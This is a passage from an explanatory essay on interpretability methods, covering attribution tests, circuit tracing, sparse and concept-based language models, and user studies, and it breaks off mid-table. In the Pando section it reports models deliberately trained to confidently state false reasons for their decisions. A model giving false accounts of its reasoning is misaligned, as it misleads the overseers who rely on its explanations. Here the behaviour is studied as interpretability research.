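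Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this weakness and report a second score for how closely the linked terms correspond. They apply the Jaccard index again, to the features in each linked pair, and average the results. In this example, the score is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4, or 0.75. For LIME and SHAP, it was about 0.97 or 0.98 on the COMPAS and Boston housing data, but only 0.659 on the FICO credit data, so more of the FICO comparison was between sums.

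### Earlier tests

Carmichael and Scheirer measured error by cosine distance, which treats each list of contributions as an arrow and compares directions. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. These are some of their results on real data:

| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
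| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 | not run |
| FICO credit risk | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 | not run |
| FICO credit risk | additive neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 | not run |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores on the GAMs are less impressive than they look, because Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional Shapley values recover a GAM's centred terms. Once the averages are added back, the test mostly checks how well the program estimates those values. SHAPR accounts for correlations between features, as the observational rule does, and Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that it did worse. It had to do worse on this test, because the answer key contains only the model's own terms, and credit a feature receives through correlation counts as an error.

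LIME's 0.949 also depends partly on how a contribution is defined. Under the second lender's scorecard, an applicant with debt at 60% gets 2 points for that debt. A surrogate fitted close to 60% would have a slope of zero, because one more percentage point of debt doesn't change the points. That slope is correct, but multiplying it by the applicant's debt gives a contribution of zero instead of 2. The FICO result is therefore a good reason not to read LIME's coefficients as shares of a curved model's score, but it doesn't show that the slopes were wrong.

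The same study included 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features, some of which had no effect on the output. Every explainer got worse as features and interactions increased, though SHAP's explanations stayed closest to the correct ones. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. LIME's average appears to improve with more features, but only because it leaves out the harder formulas, which LIME failed to explain.

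Two studies from 2021 had already compared LIME and SHAP with transparent models, with different results. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) used a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from the words in clinical notes. For one patient, SHAP's list of important words differed from the model's own list by one word, while LIME's list shared only two words with the model's. The researchers saw a similar pattern with an Explainable Boosting Machine.

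Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, on 20 datasets, in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. LIME often beat SHAP. They explained the log-odds of logistic regression and of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Both models compute log-odds by adding one term per feature, so those terms served as the right answers. They also tested a third explainer, local permutation importance, which replaces one feature of a case with values from other cases and averages the change in output. The table gives average Spearman rank correlations, which also run from −1 to 1, for three ways of scaling the data.

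| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | standardised | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | from 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression | robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | standardised | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | from 0 to 1 | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

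Each explainer comes first in at least one row. With standardised data, LIME also did best on two other measures of similarity. Scaling hardly affected the models' accuracy, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave open why it affected the explanations so much for logistic regression and so little for naive Bayes.

I suspect the problem is the answer key. For logistic regression, the key is a feature's weight times its value, which depends on where the scale puts zero. With standardised data, the applicant's debt is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the weight is 0.5, so the key is 0.6. If debt instead runs from 0 to 1, the value is 0.42 and the weight is 5, so the key is 2.1. The model is the same in both cases, and permutation importance is −0.6 in both. For naive Bayes, the key is the logarithm of a ratio of two probability densities, and rescaling a feature doesn't change that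 ratio. This is consistent with the steady scores for permutation importance in the last three rows.

It doesn't fully explain SHAP's scores, which were the same under the first two scalings and much better under the third. It also doesn't explain why permutation importance scored better than SHAP, which puzzled Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues too. For an additive score, the two methods should give values of the same size with opposite signs, like −0.6 and 0.6 here. The test ignored signs, so the gap must come from how the programs ran, for example KernelSHAP's sampling or its comparison data.

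### Who decides what the right answer is?

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that a score can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, and they answer that theirs is the only split the model itself uses. That is a good answer once the scale of each feature is fixed, but the modeller chooses the scale, and that choice changed the key above from 0.6 to 2.1.

For models that don't add up terms, the choice is wider still. Take one of the forty applicants with both a default and high debt, and the original loan tree:

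| What the key measures | Default | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of clearing that problem alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, compared with an applicant who has neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional Shapley value, compared with all hundred applicants | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Whether the tree tested the feature | yes | no |

Every row is true of the tree, but an explainer that scores perfectly on one row will lose points on another. These tests use the transparent model's own explanation as the answer key and measure how far other methods depart from it. An explanation read directly from the model scores perfectly by default if it is also the key, so the tests can't check Sokol and Vogt's guarantee.

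Some benchmarks take the answer key from the data instead. True attributions are unavailable for real tables, so *AGOP-IxG* (2026) builds synthetic ones with a known attribution for each case. However, a trained model may reach the right predictions in a different way than the designers intended. If the explainer then disagrees with the key, the disagreement could come from either the model or the explainer.

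Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by building small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. They derive most of their answer keys by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. On a plain weighted sum, every explainer had an error of zero except one version of LIME, at 0.005. When one feature could cancel another, KernelSHAP's mean squared error was 0.470, while Shapley Value Sampling's was 0.055. Both programs estimate Shapley values, so the difference comes from how they estimate them rather than from the definition.

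The design is most useful when hardly anyone would dispute the answer key. One of the hand-built networks has inputs that can't affect its prediction, so they should get no credit. DeepLIFT, an explainer for neural networks, gave them a lot of credit, with an error of 62.9 on the benchmark's scale. Lee and colleagues traced this to a popular software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. The error was zero when the step was applied where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended.

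Even when a network's rule is known, people can disagree about how to explain its output. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. Their answer key marks the atoms that belong to the pattern. They made two versions of each network, which differ only in how the last step combines the atoms' values, and both versions classified millions of real molecules without a mistake. They then tested seven explainers, including Integrated Gradients, which gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up the network's gradients along the way. Integrated Gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns with one version of the last step, but for only one pattern with the other.

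For one pattern, they also built a network that does redundant calculations with neighbouring atoms. Its predictions on real molecules were identical to the original's, but Integrated Gradients now spread credit to atoms outside the pattern. By the answer key, this is an error, and that is correct if the explanation is about which atoms the prediction depends on. It is harder to fault as an account of the computation, because the network does use those atoms. The two loan trees raised the same problem.

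### From simple models to complex ones

Good results on simple models may not carry over to complex ones, and nobody in this literature claims they do. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues call their test a sanity check because a method that fails on a simple model deserves little trust on a complex one. Carmichael and Scheirer add that typical neural networks contain more interactions than the models they tested.

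One result in their own table fits this argument poorly. On the FICO data, LIME's error was 0.949 for the GAM but only 0.193 for a neural network with the same combinations of features. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when one feature cancelled another. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on trained ones, even though the trained networks followed the intended rule less exactly. They suspect that cancellation in a hand-built network reduces the gradients to zero, while training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some signal remains.

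A failure on a simple model is still a good reason for suspicion, but whether it carries over to other models depends on the cause. An explainer that fails because it can't represent interactions will probably do worse on a model with more of them. But if it fails because of a quirk in how someone wired the network, a trained network may not share the quirk. Matuszek and colleagues therefore warn against using their benchmark to rank explainers, and say that it can't establish how common the failures are in trained networks.

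### Scores that need no key

Most large models come without a key, so researchers also use scores that require only the ability to run the model. The scores don't always agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three well-known ones:

- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation names. The output should barely fall.
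- Comprehensiveness removes those features and keeps the rest. The output should fall a long way.
- Infidelity is for explanations that give each feature a number. It alters the input and checks whether those numbers predict the change in output.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a lender refuses anyone who has both a default and high debt, or both a new job and no savings, and an applicant has all four.

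| Explanation | With only these two problems | Without these two problems | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Default and high debt" | refuse | refuse | best | worst |
| "Default and new job" | approve | approve | worst | best |

Both scores are working properly. The first explanation lists problems that guarantee a refusal, and the second lists changes that would reverse it. Izza and colleagues distinguish these as abductive and contrastive explanations, and an applicant might reasonably want either.

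Infidelity can disagree even with itself. For an explanation φ of an output s(x), it is

E [ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

where I is the alteration and E averages over the alterations someone has chosen to try. Take the loan tree and an applicant with both a default and high debt. If the alterations clear one problem at a time, the output never changes, so the best explanation gives both features 0. If they also clear both problems together, equally often, the best explanation gives each feature 1/3.

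Scoring explainers without known right answers can reverse their order. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations on sets of models that perform about equally well. On its rank measure of faithfulness, LIME scored higher than SHAP, by 0.711 to 0.626 on Californian house prices and by 0.313 to 0.290 on wine quality. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, SHAP had led on every real dataset.

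Researchers can also use a transparent model to test the scores themselves. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applies four of them to explanations taken from a decision tree. It treats these explanations as perfect, so each score should report no error. But the loan tree shows that whether an explanation is perfect also depends on what it is about. A score based on the output may penalize the branch for the applicant at 42% for including the clean record, although the tree did test it.

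Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification. Whoever designs a score must also decide which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting can determine some of these choices, though the general demand for accuracy determines none. Their example is a procedure that an American bank proposed for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters. It ranks fixed-length sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution, measured from a baseline. The form of the letter and the purpose of the disclosure rules support some of the choices in this procedure but not others.

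## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. Many developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. People can inspect these weights without understanding them, so publishing them doesn't make the network a transparent model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a peculiar reversal of natural science. Researchers know every formal fact about the network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly, yet they don't understand it.

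Every number in the loan tree belongs to something with a name, such as debt, but a neuron in a language model often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. One suggested cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. "Neuron 3,071 in layer 9 added 0.02 to the score for 'yes'" could be an endogenous and exactly true explanation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

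Researchers therefore describe the network in other features, study a second model, or do both, so most of their explanations are exogenous. The main exceptions are explanations that come from experiments on the input. Tokens are the model's own features and are mostly readable, so anyone can check a counterfactual such as "Without the third sentence, the model would have answered no" by running the model without that sentence.

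### Another model as a stand-in

The weights of many widely used models are secret. Outsiders can send in text and get an answer, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so they often study an open model instead and hope that the findings transfer to the closed one. There is less reason to trust these stand-ins than LIME's surrogates, because they were not trained to imitate the model they are supposed to explain. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether such findings transfer in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

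The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the team computed a model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. This gives two measures of agreement between a pair of models:

- Prediction fidelity is r² between the two models' log-odds, over all questions.
- Attribution fidelity is r² between the changes in their log-odds, over all removed sentences.

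r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Shuffling the sentence attributions gave 0.175 and repeating the measurements gave at least 0.913, so 0.451 is well above chance but far below the limit set by measurement error.

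Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that agree on the answer often disagree on the reasons. Their own follow-up makes the contrast much less striking:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models were right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
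| Correct answer is no, and both models were right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two models that are usually right will both have high log-odds on one group of questions and low log-odds on the other. Their log-odds then correlate strongly, even if their confidence within each group is barely related. Removing a sentence compares a model with itself on the same question, so the difference between the groups cancels out. The gap in the first row therefore comes largely from how the answers cluster. The low attribution fidelity is harder to dismiss, because in a typical pair, less than half of the variation in how removing sentences affects one model is predictable from the effects on the other.

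The team also examined the open models' attention weights, which control how much information a model draws from each token. Average attention was very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention barely predicted the effect of removing sentences from another model's input, with a median of 0.002.

A formula for the change in log-odds helps to explain how models can be so similar inside and still differ in what affects their answers:

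Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

Δz is the change in the network's final internal state, v is the direction along which that state separates yes from no, and θ is the angle between them. A large change at right angles to v has no effect on the answer. The size of the change agreed well across open models (0.843), but its alignment with v did not (0.201), so the same sentence can greatly change the internal states of two networks while changing only one network's answer.

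Deleting sentences showed which ones the answer depended on, and the attention weights barely predicted this. The result held even though attention has high translucency, in Sokol and Vogt's sense, and deletion has almost none.

A stand-in model can still work in favourable cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions Qwen was right only 47% of the time, and its confidence in its answer didn't help to tell the good cases from the bad.

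This kind of check is limited because measuring attribution fidelity requires removing sentences from the closed model's input, which already gives the closed model's own attributions. A stand-in would be more useful for questions about internal circuits, but Chlenski and colleagues warn that removing sentences may not be the right test for those. It would also be useful for models that reveal no probabilities, such as the GPT-5 and Claude families, which the study therefore had to leave out.

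### Replacing parts of the network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that starts from the network itself and imitates some of its parts. Each layer of a language model usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Circuit tracing imitates the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network made of learned features. Each feature reads the language model's state at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

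Training minimises

Σ over layers ‖y − ŷ‖² + a penalty for active features

where y is the real MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The first term rewards close imitation. The second keeps most features switched off at any moment, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. The method then has three more steps:

1. Put the reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs. The result is the replacement model.
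2. For one prompt, hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original network. At each layer, add an error term equal to y − ŷ. This gives the local replacement model.
3. Draw a graph of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and prune the weak connections.

For a prompt that begins an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to the output "DAG". With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature add up, so the graph describes the local replacement model much as a list of points describes a scorecard.

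How well it describes the original network is less certain. The replacement model in step 1 predicted the same next token as an 18-layer research model on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a small model, using different transcoders and its own prompts, so a match rate means little without a description of the prompts.

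*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local replacement model in step 2 always matches the original exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 on that prompt and the features reconstruct 8. The error term is 2, which brings the total to 10. On an altered prompt, the MLP might output 6 and the features 7, and adding the old error term would give 9. The exact match on the first prompt is no evidence that the features are right, because even with useless features the error term would supply everything they missed.

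A better measure is how much of the graph consists of error terms, which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. In the best one, 61.7% of the influence from the input to the output passed only through features. The share can be much lower for a particular prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.

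Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the network drew on that word. The reason is probably that "Aunt" came before it.

### The same outputs by other steps

Ameisen and colleagues state that even a transcoder with perfect reconstruction might not use the network's own mechanisms, so they tested their graphs by changing features inside the original network. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. Changes in the local replacement model and in the original network had similar effects one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.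 The graphs are therefore a fairly good source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but a poor one for long chains.

Some of the divergence comes from the transcoder's design. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. If the original network contains the longer chain, the simpler graph is wrong about the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. Similarly, D + H − DH gives all the loan tree's decisions but leaves out the order of its tests.

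Circuit tracing is exogenous in both senses, since it uses a separately trained network and new features. Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid both in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits directly through the MLP's own neurons. They found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations. Such a circuit is much closer to an endogenous explanation, although someone still has to work out what each neuron responds to.

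### Networks with very few connections

Another approach is to train a network that people can read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

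For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it. Their pruning method fixes all units outside the circuit at their average activations. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

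The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The team predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Both the complete network and the pruned one made the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unexpected failure has better support than one that only fits the cases used to find it.

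These circuits come close to being endogenous because they consist of the network's own units and weights, with no second model imitating it. Their weakness is that pruning alters the network. For the eighty loan applicants who have either both problems or neither, the debt test alone gives the right decision. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could therefore return that test and drop the default test, even though the tree refuses forty of these applicants without using their debt.

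Gao and colleagues partly guard against this by also removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Performance dropped sharply, whereas removing the debt test would not lower performance on those eighty applicants. They still consider their method an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the network's true computations.

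It is also doubtful whether the network as a whole counts as transparent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule had to pass two tests on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%.

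In the OpenAI model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights reliably passed. The rate was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still have no short description of this kind. A weight could also pass without anyone knowing what it does, because the rule describes only when the weight matters.

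Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense networks. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. But a sparse model used in this way is again a surrogate, and its circuits are exogenous to the dense model.

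### Concepts in the last step

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make only one step of the network readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it re-expresses its internal state in terms of concepts, which come from a library of more than 33,000. The score for a possible token y is then an exact sum:

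ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no concept.

This has the same structure as the scorecard, with concepts as its features. The contributions are the numbers the model adds in its last step, so they are endogenous to that step. They don't explain how the network derived the concepts from the text. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

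Their definition of inherent interpretability requires more than that an explanation come from the model itself. The variables in an explanation must take part in the computation, which is close to Sokol and Vogt's requirement. The explanation must also correctly predict the effect of changing those variables, and the model must have been trained to handle such changes. The concept labels must be accurate, and the concepts must account for a stated share of the prediction, with the residual reported.

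As with concept bottlenecks, the labels can be misleading even when the arithmetic is right, for example if the variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The condition about training addresses the problem of finding a neutral colour to cover part of a picture. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so hiding a word to test whether it matters gives the model a kind of input it saw in training.

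Making the model readable reduces its efficiency much less here than in the sparse networks. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, most of the computation remains as obscure as before.

### Recovering a planted decision tree

Researchers rarely know the rule a language model follows, but they can train a model to follow a known one. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to follow randomly generated decision trees. For example, a model might take ten named facts about a car and output whether to buy it, using a tree that depends on one to four of those facts.

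One third of the models had also been trained to give the true rule as the reason for their decisions, one third had been trained to confidently give a false rule based on other facts, and one third had no training in giving reasons. This difference matters because a tool that looks inside a model might seem useful only because nobody had prompted the model to state its rule.

An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one explanation method for those cases. One language model used this material to write a rule, and another applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of new cases in which the result matched the original model's decision. Most of the averages have a margin of about two points either way.

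| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

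Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it had learned to give true ones, but was worse than having no explanation when the reasons were false. Of the other methods, only the two gradient methods helped. They measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, and relevance patching is a refined version of this approach. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

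This pattern fits the distinction fairly well. The gradient methods use the model's own computation and inputs, while the last two methods in the table depend on separately trained networks. The logit lens is an exception, because it didn't help even though it also needs no second model. It passes a layer's internal state through the model's own output step to see which tokens that state already makes likely.

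Zhong and colleagues have a more direct explanation, which is that the logit lens gave true information about the model's internal state, but little of it concerned the decision. They scored each fact with each method and checked what the scores depended on. Whether the fact belonged to the planted rule explained 55.5% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, beyond what the fact's name and value explained. It explained only 2.3% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored.

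When the rules used four facts, every investigator was right only 57% to 61% of the time, although relevance patching was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the thresholds. Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped as much as most forms of access to the network. A program without access to the model's internals did about as well as plain gradients. It used only the ten decisions and the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted those decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns.

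The results don't show that the circuits were false, since the investigator may have failed to use true ones. The circuit-tracing and autoencoder tools may also have been at a disadvantage, because they came from a public collection built for Gemma 2 before the team planted any rules. Also, the planted tree specifies only what a model should output. The models followed their trees in at least 95% of test cases, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the networks store the rules as trees.

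### Would a random network give the same explanation?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several popular methods, including feature attributions, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

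In a small demonstration, the paper uses an untrained language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The information came from the words in the reviews, so its presence in the internal states didn't mean that the model had worked out the sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to treat every explanation as a surrogate model and test it statistically. A researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The researcher then reports the remaining error and uncertainty, and also runs the method on a suitable comparison, such as the same network with random weights. If the results are similar, the method hasn't found anything the network learned.

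By this standard, even a branch read off the loan tree is a surrogate. It answers questions about the tree's decision for anyone who meets its conditions without error, but leaves many other questions unanswered. A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. One cause is what the paper calls overdetermination. The forty applicants with both a default and high debt are an example, because removing either problem alone doesn't change the tree's decision. Anyone can read the tree's tests to find out which explanation is correct, but for a network the paper recommends more targeted experiments.

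Steerling-8B's contributions would add up to its scores even if it had never been trained, and a local replacement model built from random features would still match the original on the prompt it was built for. Likewise, the branches of a loan tree with randomly chosen tests would accurately describe that tree. This isn't a problem for the tree, because "debt" means the applicant's debt however the tree uses it. But a concept variable gets its meaning from training, so contributions that add up exactly are no evidence that its label is right.

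## Does a truthful explanation stay true once someone interprets it?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues found in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) that people who look at a diagram of a decision tree tend to take the top feature for the most important one. On the loan tree, this habit gives an arbitrary answer. The lender's tree tests default first, while the equivalent tree tests debt first and makes the same decision for every applicant. Whether people conclude that default or debt matters most will therefore depend on which diagram they see.

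The habit can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the lender uses its tree in a town where only 2 of every 100 applicants have defaulted and 50 have high debt. The default test is still at the top of the tree, but the debt test now decides 98 of every 100 applications.

"The tree tests default first" is an exact endogenous explanation. "Default matters most" is the reader's own addition, and nothing in the tree guarantees it. Sokol and Vogt accept this. They cite the finding about root features themselves, and they adopt an earlier definition by Sokol and Flach:

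Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

Context includes the reader's background knowledge. The guarantee of truthfulness covers the transparent information that the reasoning starts from, but not the reasoning.

### What people make of a transparent model

Bell and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school group saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and the real estate group saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with a black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values) and a transparent model (a decision tree or a linear regression), in random order. Everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall, and people with a decision tree also saw its diagram. Participants then had to predict the model's output for one case and name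 the feature that mattered most overall.

The transparent models gave no significant advantage on either task. On the second task, people with a decision tree did worst in both surveys. They often picked the root feature or one at the end of a branch, although they had already received the right answer. But the scores are probably too low, because the question showed a single case while asking about the whole model, and some participants named the feature that mattered most for that case. On the loan tree, someone could reasonably answer "default" for an applicant who had defaulted, since the tree used no other feature in that case.

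Professionals misread accurate displays too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, along with questions meant to expose six common problems. For one problem, the researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income spike at 38. The displays showed the spike accurately, but it came from the damaged data. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One participant, looking at a GAM, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

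Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw either a GAM's own plots or SHAP plots for an ensemble of boosted trees. 5.6% accurately described what the score axis represented in explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the curves of single features and for the overall rankings. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions. People with GAM plots read values more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP plots. This is some evidence for explanations read directly from a model, although the two groups saw plots of different models.

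Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw correct plots, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness as low.

Transparency can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models made identical predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see how they worked. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and transparency made people worse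 at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause. A loan officer might similarly check that 42% is over the threshold without checking whether the 42% is correct.

These studies are several years old, and the newer work is smaller. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. This fits the 2020 survey, in which people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

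### From a table to a letter

Most loan applicants have no training in reading a tree or a table of Shapley values. Developers therefore increasingly use language models to turn such tables into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual steps:

1. Run the predictive model on a case and compute its Shapley values.
2. Keep the features with the largest values, ignoring sign. Their study keeps three.
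3. Put these features into a prompt with the applicant's data, typical values for accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and instructions for the text.
4. Have a language model, the narrator, write the explanation.

For the applicant whose debt is 42% of income, the interventional Shapley values are −0.05 for the clean record and 0.45 for debt. Suppose the narrator writes: "We refused your application mainly because your debt is 45% of your income. Your repayment record also counted against you."

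To score this text, a second language model reads it and records the rank, sign and value it gives for each feature. A program then compares the record with the table:

| | In the table | In the letter | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | debt first, default second | debt first, default second | 2 of 2 |
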